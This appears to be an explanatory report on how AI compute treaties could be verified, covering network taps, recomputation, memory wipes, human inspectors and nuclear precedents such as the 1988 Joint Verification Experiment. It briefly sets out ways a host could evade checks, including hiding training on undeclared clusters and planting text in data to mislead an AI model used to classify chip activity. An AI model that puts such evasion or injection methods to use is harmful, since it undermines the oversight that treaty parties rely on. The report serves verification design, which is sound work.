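# Human inspectors for AI compute treaties: placing, staffing and checking them

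## What an AI compute treaty would limit and how it could be checked

An AI compute treaty would limit how many advanced AI chips its member states run, or what they run on them. No such treaty exists. By early December 2026 the United States and China, the two states that would most likely have to lead one, had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had announced no negotiations on limiting chips.

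AI compute treaties exist only as proposals, mostly from research groups. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, wrote one of the stricter ones. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, along with research they judge dangerous, until development could continue without a risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's AI in the meantime. Other groups want to slow AI development without halting it. They call this "pacing", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives, in one country or worldwide.

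The parties need to limit something that a distrustful rival can check. Chips are easier to check than capability, which is hard to measure, or ideas, which are impossible to count. A few factories make these physical objects, which need a great deal of electricity and sit in buildings an inspector can walk into.

### Chips, operations and the limits a treaty could set

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The chips sit in racks, which are metal cabinets somewhat larger than a refrigerator. A data centre is a building full of racks, with the power, cooling and cabling to run them. Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, they feed a model vast amounts of data and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, they run the finished model to answer prompts or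 carry out tasks. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange adjustments over fast cables, while inference can often run within a single rack.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A treaty might, for instance, forbid any run above 10^26 operations. The example used from here on is an imaginary data centre with 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, or 100,800 chips in all. If each chip delivers 10^15 useful operations a second, which is about right for current hardware, the site performs roughly 10^20 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in eleven and a half days. One per cent of the site, or 14 racks, would need a little over three years to do the same.

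A limit on operations is in practice a limit on chips multiplied by time, so anyone who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the most operations it could have run in a given period. But as developers find better training methods, they get a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a limit that was safe when the parties signed may be too high two years later.

### What the inspecting side has to find out

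A treaty would require each party to declare its chips and the sites that hold them. The inspecting side, either a rival state or an international body, would then check that the declared chips are at those sites, that the host (the state, company or site under inspection) uses them as declared, and that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere.

Counting chips is the easiest of these checks, though counting 100,800 of them behind locked cabinet doors is still a large task. Checking their use is harder, because a chip looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what a host might have to prove: that a set of chips does only inference, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The UN's *verification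 of frontier ai* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, adds the size and speed of a developer's computing resources to the things worth verifying. It also sets the condition that checks must not expose the developer's trade secrets or weaken its security, which matters for every kind of check discussed here.

An "inference only" rule would also allow some of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up a good part of training, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. A host could generate millions of attempts at a declared data centre, in full view of inspectors, and adjust the weights on a much smaller, undeclared cluster.

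Undeclared chips are the most serious of these problems, partly because even perfect knowledge of the declared site would be worth little if the host had a similar one hidden elsewhere.

### The technical tools and how ready they are

A network tap is a device on a cable that records either a copy of the data passing through or a fingerprint of it, which is a short code that comes out differently if anyone later alters the data. Fingerprints let the host keep the data private but prevent it from rewriting the record. Taps can help detect training because heavy traffic between racks suggests it. Racks typically connect to two networks, a very fast one for the exchanges that training needs and another for prompts and answers. A tap records only the cable it is attached to, so someone still has to establish that there are no other cables. The technique works at small scale. Amodo, a hardware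 firm that develops these tools and so has an interest in their success, is running a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, far short of 1,400 racks.

Recomputation starts from the tap's record. The inspecting side picks some of the recorded computations at random and a separate machine reruns them from the same inputs, which should give matching results. Sampling limits how much has to be rerun. If the inspecting side reruns one computation in a thousand, a host that runs a thousand forbidden ones has about a 63% chance of having at least one of them picked. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers, so the host must either fix the order or log enough detail to reproduce it. A match proves only that the recorded program gave the recorded output, not whether that program was training a model. A second machine owned by the inspecting side may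 leak the host's code and its customers' prompts, but if the host owns the machine, the inspecting side cannot be certain what it ran. Recomputation is at the same one-rack stage as the taps, and Amodo's pilot combines the two.

Memory wipes are meant to erase anything a rack may have stored between checks. The inspecting side fills the rack's memory with random data and asks for all of it back. If the rack returns every bit, it had no room for anything else, such as a half-trained model, and the host can then reload the approved weights. If a rack is wiped often enough, it cannot accumulate much progress on a forbidden run. Memory wipes are the least mature of the tools. In an early test, Amodo needed about 24 hours to wipe a single rack and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might reduce both figures, but this is only a suggestion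 so far.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used from outside the host country and without its permission. Of the four tools, they are the only ones already in daily use and the only ones that bear directly on undeclared chips. How well they would work depends on the size of the site. If a 72-chip rack draws around 130 kilowatts, the example data centre needs some 180 megawatts before cooling, and its substations and heat would be hard to disguise. Fourteen racks need less than two megawatts, about what a hospital or a modest factory might use. It is unsettled whether even large sites would be found. The question of whether China could be hiding large data centres appears in *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a discussion of what the US government would want to know before slowing down. The AI Futures Project's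 treaty plan estimates that 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring, but only at the optimistic end of its range.

Assessments of the verification tools differ mainly in emphasis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, concluded that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment in new equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, described the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of further testing. Both can be right, because a method can be sound in principle before any data centre uses it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes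 further, arguing that states need not wait for the tools if they are willing to place human inspectors inside AI companies, which it calls whole-lab inspection.

### Two nuclear models

Almost everyone who writes about checking an AI agreement cites a nuclear precedent. Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear weapons policy, observed in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often conflate two practices that have little in common.

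One model for checking a treaty is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes within states to detect in good time if anyone diverts enough material to matter for a weapon. The other is arms control between states, in which rivals agree to limit their arsenals or testing and each wants to know whether the other is complying. Arms control has no standard form of verification. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, allowed extremely intrusive inspections, whereas the monitoring system of the treaty banning nuclear tests works entirely at a distance.

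A compute treaty would need something from both nuclear safeguards and arms control, which may be why writers confuse the two. Like safeguards, it would cover commercial equipment, mostly in private hands, that has both a legitimate use and a forbidden one. The IAEA's framing of its task carries over quite well, as a question of how many chips could go missing, and for how long, before it mattered. But the relationship between the parties would be like that in arms control. Both would keep the technology and have secrets to protect, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Who employs the inspectors also matters. IAEA inspectors work for an international organisation, while under the INF Treaty Americans inspected Soviet sites and Soviet officials inspected American ones.

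Counting and sealing, the main methods of nuclear safeguards, would cover only part of an AI inspector's job, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in a second without leaving its rack. Fuel from a power reactor, by contrast, has to be moved elsewhere and go through a good deal of processing before it can become a bomb.

Panda and McKeon write that the available technology has constrained nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI.

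### Where the politics stand

Much of the pressure for an agreement in 2026 came from inside the industry. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter to the US government on 28 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the field, put the number at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. They requested the means of checking a slowdown but stopped short of requesting a slowdown. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

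In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself when the plan's author runs the company that is winning the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

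The UN Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced AI. The governments disagreed widely. Shang and Tan (2026), in Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. China called in general terms for solidarity and cooperation.

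Talks between Washington and Beijing, which go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, have moved a little. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two announcements differ even on the name, with the American one using "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public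 on who would staff the channel or which incidents would count.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on its risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. The one concrete result was an agreement that does not limit chips. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the two countries agreed that neither would launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

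The existing limits on chips are US export controls, which need no consent from China and put no inspectors there. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, this time also for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls complicate any later treaty, because Washington would learn from a full declaration of China's chips how well they had worked. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with import duties.

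## Dividing the work between inspectors and instruments

An inspector who stands beside a running computer learns "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). But the inspector can count the racks, compare serial numbers with the host's declaration, follow a cable to its far end and ask what is behind a door that is not on the plan.

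The initiative's full report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, treats this narrow view as an advantage. Inspectors using only their own senses in a data centre would notice the layout, hardware and connections they were sent to check, but very little that the host needs to hide. American and Soviet negotiators managed to agree on inspection rules for missile sites, where a glance could reveal far more. The advantage shrinks if the building also houses military equipment, so the report advises states to keep data centres and military equipment apart where they can.

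All this suggests that people should check objects and instruments should check computations. That is a good starting rule, but inspectors can't check every object, and the instruments also need checking.

### When inspectors visit

Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, enough to fill the example data centre of 1,400 racks 37 times. If two inspectors need an hour to open one rack, read its 72 serial numbers and trace its cables, the whole site would take them 40 working weeks. Ten pairs could finish in four weeks, which both sides might accept once but probably not every month.

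*Verification for International AI Governance* likewise rules out frequent full inspections and keeps physical inspection for three purposes. Inspectors would first check all the hardware at a site against the host's declaration (a baseline inspection). They would later recheck small parts of it when the host had repaired or replaced equipment, or when the inspecting side suspected a violation and demanded a challenge inspection. They would also make random visits, mainly to collect any evidence about the chips' activity that is available only on site.

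Rechecks after repairs could easily become most of the work. If one chip in twenty failed each year, the example site would replace about 14 a day, and each replacement could be used to bring in something undeclared. Inspectors would have to live at the site to attend them all.

The report's plan relies on seals, cameras and other sensors between visits, and on monitoring the gates through which people and equipment pass. These sensors can show that someone has opened a rack without showing what the rack computes. A host therefore gives away little information by accepting them, as long as both sides have examined them and know what they can record.

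People might also help check computations. The report uses "assessor" for someone who examines code, data or models and judges whether they comply. Software could do most of this inside a sealed system that releases only a verdict, but it would apply only the tests its designers had thought of. An assessor could fill in while the software is immature, and later take cases where the software raises an alarm or the inspecting side does not believe its verdict.

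Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so the report suggests that assessors work in a closed facility that both sides monitor, and send out only a single bit for each judgement, compliant or not. Afterwards they might have to stay away from governments and leading AI companies for some years. In the extreme case they would live in isolation for years, which the report considers unworkable in most circumstances. It also doubts that a person can add much to what software finds in something as large as a training data set, though a plan for an inference job is short enough to read. Assessors therefore look more useful for hearing appeals than for routine checks.

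### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from four things the inspecting side must establish: that the host's chips did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters of chips. A host that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so strengthening the others does little good.

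Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself. Three are technical and three rely on people.

One technical layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip would start only with approved software and would sign a record of each job. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but chip makers put speed first, and attackers have often beaten such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

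A trial in August 2026 shows what these features can do between parties willing to cooperate. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Google's Gemini model without showing Google the prompts or getting access to the model's weights. The trial relied on hardware attestation, in which a machine signs a statement of what software it is running. As MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, this still required some trust in Google. An auditor may accept having to trust a company in this way, but a rival government probably would not.

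The other two technical layers place separate devices near the chips. One uses network taps, and the other combines analog sensors with recomputation. The sensors measure quantities such as power and heat to estimate how much work a site is doing, and recomputation tests whether the declared jobs account for that work. The host can add these devices to chips it already owns, and their designers can put security before speed. But the devices observe the chips only from outside. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require changing hardware that manufacturers build tightly around the chip, and a tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. Sensors leave a margin of error in which a host could hide a small share of its computing. Narrowing that margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide.

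The layers based on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues rate them as the simplest and the quickest to start. They rely on the fact that a large-scale violation needs many people to keep quiet. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors from OpenAI, and the Gemini paper lists 1,254. How well these layers would work is unclear. A state could confine a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and AI that takes over research work makes such a group easier to assemble. Intelligence agencies do not need the host's consent, but other countries cannot easily check the agencies' reports.

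Baker and colleagues count visits to suspected sites among 15 supplementary methods rather than their six layers, reasoning that a determined host could evade them, for instance by building underground. This understates the importance of inspectors, because the technical layers depend on them. Somebody has to open a random sample of sealed enclosures to look for tampering, and confirm that chips are in their recorded locations between the factory and the scrapyard.

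That dependence also weakens the case for stacking layers. Suppose each of three technical layers misses a given violation 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the same inspectors vouch for the equipment in all three, and the host has a 10% chance of getting doctored equipment past them, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 11%. Even perfect devices would only bring it down to 10%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but that would be true of the technical layers only if different people, preferably with different employers, checked each one.

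### Simple parts and distrusted chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) shows in more detail how people and devices would support each other. It assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Taps send only fingerprints out of the site. The host feeds a random sample of the data into a small group of isolated computers inside its own site, which rerun the work, check it against the rules and release a brief verdict.

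That again raises the problem of who owns the computers. Cankaya thinks building an advanced chip that both rivals trust is hopeless. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the traces of other elements in its silicon, without altering the circuit's layout, and that inspectors would almost certainly miss the change even with an electron microscope. So each side supplies its own computers, all of them receive the same data, and no verdict is released until their results match.

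Only the parts that direct the data have to satisfy both sides, and Cankaya keeps these simple enough to examine. For example, the splitter that copies a signal from one optical fibre into two can be just strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If a part needs closer study, the host fits a spare and the inspector takes the original to a laboratory.

The scheme requires physical security. Cameras, sensors or guards would constantly monitor the outer perimeter, the cables of the taps, who enters the building and which devices they touch. Sensors would also check for radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. No amount of inspection would make either side trust a processor made by the other, but the design does not require that trust.

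Cankaya wants as little manual inspection as possible, partly because inspectors can steal secrets. To reduce that risk, the host could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Even a small random sample could also mean millions of jobs to screen every day, so software would have to read them. Cankaya cites an early example by Hausenloy and Li, who used Anthropic's Claude model to judge from readings of power, memory and temperature whether chips were training or doing inference. Unlike a human assessor, such a program can be erased after use. But a host could plant text in its data to mislead the program, and Cankaya lists resistance to this as an unsolved problem.

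The design is a working draft, and its largest gap is in the work that depends most on people. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. A tap on the wrong cable will accurately record the wrong traffic, and the later cross-checks might not reveal the mistake. Both sides would need trained people present during installation.

### People first, instruments first or a handover

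Inspection is more mature than the instruments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on chips. Ansari considers physical inspection the only one of the six verification methods that is deployable now. Counters inside the chip that tally its operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, by one estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough.

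The grade somewhat overrates inspection. Nothing technical prevents a state from sending people to a data centre every few months, but the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible, according to another of Ansari's sources. It would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests on sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A compute treaty between rivals would need something close to that. Ansari also notes that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

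Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who worked with Uppsala University's data on arms control, would put instruments first. Their paper *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. It finds that inspectors who worked for international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. For AI, the three researchers propose continuously collecting data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, as well as any readings companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

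The automatic trigger is a good idea whichever side one takes. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because international organisations account for the heavy use of remote monitoring, and 95% of the two-party arrangements in the data used inspectors from the parties themselves. A treaty that began with the United States and China might well follow the two-party pattern. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* adds that international inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while states' own inspectors looked more closely at particular items, which is closer to what checking racks and cables requires. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubts that the record of arms control inspections offers more than limited guidance for AI.

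Electricity data alone also cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. The proposed network could show that a large site exists and is busy, but establishing what the site is computing would require taps and recomputation, which are still limited to the scale of a single rack.

The AI Frontiers article also treats the instruments as immature but draws the opposite conclusion. It proposes inspecting whole labs, because a hostile government might defeat any privacy-preserving device now available. It accepts that trade secrets would leak, but argues that rivals can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. The slowdown would then allow years for developing better tools.

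A people-first regime is the quickest to start, but it still depends on technology. The inspectors would read logs from monitoring systems that the company itself runs. They are not much better than machines at spotting a well-forged log, but they can question the employee who submitted the job. The argument about theft is also easier to accept for a commercial laboratory than for a military one. To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers also relies on chip-supply audits, satellite images and electricity data.

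A compromise is to give human inspectors wide access at first and reduce it as devices are shown to work. This would suit a strict treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which could hardly wait years for new hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise describes human assessors as a possible stopgap until automated tests are ready.

This seems the most workable of the three, though the handover could cause trouble. The host will want to end intrusive access as soon as a device exists, while the inspecting side will want to keep both the access and the device. The treaty would have to state in advance what a device must achieve before it replaces an inspector. To test this, the two could work side by side, with test violations hidden for both to find. People would still do some of the work, including installing equipment, tracing cables and examining seals.

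The table shows how the work might divide once the devices function as intended.

| Claim to check | What people do | What instruments do | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are at the site, with no others | Count and identify them at the baseline inspection; recheck after repairs | Seals, cameras and gate sensors watch between visits | Swaps during the many routine repairs |
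| All data passes through the taps | Trace cables; examine splitters and enclosures | Sensors listen for radio and sound signals | Slow leaks too faint to detect |
| The monitoring devices are genuine | Attend installation; take samples to a laboratory | Each side's computers check the other's results | Sabotage inside a chip, which inspection may never reveal |
| The chips did the declared work and nothing else | Very little unaided; question staff about odd results | Taps, recomputation and power readings | Unproven at full scale; small jobs fit within the margin of error |
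| The work was permitted | Assessors judge disputed cases | Software screens a random sample | Assessors remember secrets; a host may fool the software |
| Chips went where the records place them | Check samples from factory to scrapyard | Chip registers and cameras | Chips sold before the treaty |
| There are no undeclared sites | Interview staff, hear whistleblowers and visit suspected sites | Satellites and electricity data | Small or scattered sites with few, loyal staff |

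## Designing and testing the checks together with the other side

The host will worry that a network tap built by the inspecting side contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspecting side will worry that one built by the host skips the traffic that matters. A certificate from the builder won't resolve either worry, because the builder is the party under suspicion. The arms control solution is for the two sides to design the device together, or at least to examine each other's devices before anyone relies on them.

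Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the host's fear of spying and the inspecting side's doubts about compliance reinforce each other. A host that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the inspecting side asks for more access. Better analysis does not solve this, because software that can detect a forbidden training run from a set of readings can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. Daley wants joint tests to begin before governments settle into fixed positions. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismologists, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

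### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They didn't ratify it until 1990, and much of the public argument in those 16 years was about how to measure the other side's explosions.

The Soviet Union preferred seismology. Distant stations record the waves from an explosion, and a formula converts their size into a yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the formula as M = A + B log q + a correction, where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction depends on the rock under the test site. Hot rock deep under the Nevada site weakens the waves, so a formula fitted to Nevada overstates the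 yield of explosions where the rock is cooler. When the United States set off 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300. The same error would make a lawful 40-kiloton test appear to be at the limit. To find the correction for Soviet sites, the United States needed yields and rock samples from those sites, which it did not have.

The American alternative, CORRTEX, used a cable lowered into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave destroyed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface timed how quickly it got shorter. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which was used to work out the yield. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, written on the eve of the first joint test, reported the US government's view that seismic estimates could be wrong by as much as 100%. Soviet officials would consider on-site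 methods only if they were "non-intrusive", meaning they revealed the size of the explosion but nothing about the bomb's design.

Private scientists began this work before the governments did. Cochran (1987) recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed in May 1986 to demonstrate seismic monitoring from inside the two countries. Government scientists met in Geneva that July, and diplomats followed 16 months later. At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments decided to try the competing methods on a nuclear explosion in each country. According to the official statement from the day of the first test (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

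Soviet specialists had been working in Nevada since April 1988, and 45 were there by August. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* counted 34 American technicians at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Americans brought their own drilling rig, and a caption in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* mentions 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment being flown there on military aircraft. On 28 June each side handed over the yields and geology of five of its past explosions, so that the other could correct its seismic formula. On 17 August the Americans exploded a bomb 2,020 feet below the Nevada desert while both teams took measurements. The teams repeated the exercise at Semipalatinsk in September. Each side planned to try both methods and share the data.

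The rules ran to 105 pages. Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp in Nevada without an invitation, and each side could search the other's luggage. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. American officials called it a misunderstanding and kept the three from returning. The first explosion went ahead on schedule a month later. Without an agreed right to search and an obvious small penalty, the discovery might have ended the project.

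Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, more than any procedure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* collects several similar memories, but they are poor evidence about the instruments. The protocol that the two governments added to the treaty in 1990 contains both methods, and the best sign of how the methods compared is that neither government had to give up its own.

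### How the 1990 protocol dealt with suspect equipment

Under the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), the inspecting side may use either method, or both, on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. For tests above 35 kilotons, it may send people to examine the hole and the surrounding rock. Each country names three of its seismic stations where the other's staff can install instruments. If the host carries out too few large tests, the inspecting side may use the cable on smaller ones to build confidence and improve its own remote sensors. It may do this up to twice a year at first, and later once a year.

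The rules on equipment would transfer most directly to AI. The host first receives a complete set of the instruments and has 45 days to examine every component. It must state in writing what it rejects, and the inspecting side can change the design and try again. Before a test, the inspecting side delivers two identical sets of the main instruments in sealed containers. The host mixes the sensor cables from the two sets, chooses one set for use, and may study the other for up to 30 days with nobody from the inspecting side in the room. Both sides put their seals on the chosen set, and the inspectors may travel with it to the test site. The inspectors also make two identical copies of the recordings, and the host picks one.

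If the inspecting side hides a transmitter in one of the two sets, the host has an even chance of choosing that set for study. Over ten such tests, the chance that it never does so is less than one in a thousand. If both sets contain transmitters, the host will certainly have one to study. The inspecting side is protected too, because it built the instruments and can check its seals before using them. But the method catches only what the host's laboratory can find, so repeating the choice won't expose a flaw hidden well enough in both sets. This risk is serious with a processor, though minor with a cable.

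The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with bringing about the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine give it less credit and argue that American officials who wanted to continue testing had presented a manageable uncertainty as a fatal flaw. The 1974 treaty already provided for an exchange of test data once it was ratified, but Washington did not seek ratification, so the exchange had to wait until 1988. With a sensible correction for the rock, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from a country that kept to the limit. The two countries carried out about 500 tests during the dispute.

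Both accounts can be true. A joint test can remove a technical objection, but it can't persuade a government that was using the objection as an excuse. It can at least expose the excuse, because a government that still refuses after a successful test has to give a different reason.

The seismic correction has a close parallel in AI. Power readings can suggest whether a rack is training a model, but only after someone has recorded what known jobs look like on that hardware. A foreign government can't obtain such records for the host's data centres without help. Exchanging power readings from a few declared jobs on each side would calibrate these sensors, as the June 1988 exchange did for seismology, and would cost far less than a nuclear test.

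### The UK-Norway Initiative

No state will let foreign inspectors bring their own electronics up to a nuclear warhead, so Britain and Norway rehearsed an arrangement in which the host supplies the equipment. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes three years of work on how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country had dismantled a warhead.

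The two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a non-nuclear state called Luvania. The swap kept British weapon secrets out of the exercise and made each side see the problem from the other's position. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt where a real one would have plutonium. The inspectors toured the mock weapons laboratory in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantlement. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, observed the exercise.

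For this visit the two countries had jointly designed a measuring device, and each had built a copy. A detector read the gamma rays from a closed container, and an electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material. The unit then showed a green or red light and deleted the readings. Nobody could check the light against the readings, so confidence in the result had to come from the device's design. The builders used standard commercial parts in separate modules. If the inspectors wanted to examine a module, the host could fit a spare and hand over the original. The device gave the right answer all four times the inspectors used it.

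The rest of the inspection went less smoothly. To stop the host from swapping the seals it had supplied, the inspectors added glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern and compared the pictures later. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had too few escorts. At times the inspectors outnumbered them, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. Both teams had thought the first visit settled most questions of access, but then found many details still to negotiate. The Norwegians also learned that answers that are harmless individually may reveal a secret when combined, so the report suggests that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen them all.

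Both teams finished with high confidence, despite weaknesses that the report calls obvious. Their confidence reflected their cooperation more than their ability to catch a cheat. They had grown friendlier as the work went on, and the inspectors never authenticated the equipment the host had supplied, as they would have to in a real inspection. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily such confidence could be disrupted. By the time of a later report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), confidence in verification had become one of that project's three research subjects.

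The exercise also did not establish whether the object was a bomb of the declared type in the first place. The inspectors could follow a container from room to room, but a green light showed only that it held the expected kind of material. The report calls this the "initialization problem" and offers no solution. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face a similar problem, since proof that a rack is running the same model as last week does not show that the model passed the agreed tests. The problem may be easier to solve for AI, because the two sides could fingerprint the model's weights in the same session as they test it, while no nuclear power will open a warhead to give foreign inspectors a reference reading.

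### Pilots, workshops and proposals for AI

Amodo describes two pilots, neither of them a joint project between rival governments. Its own combines taps and recomputation on one rack. The other belongs to Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to servers with Nvidia's H100 chips inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That is better than letting a developer choose its own tests. Amodo describes how both pilots are set up but gives no results, so they are better evidence that the checks are being tested than that they work. A foreign government would also want to know which government funds the red team.

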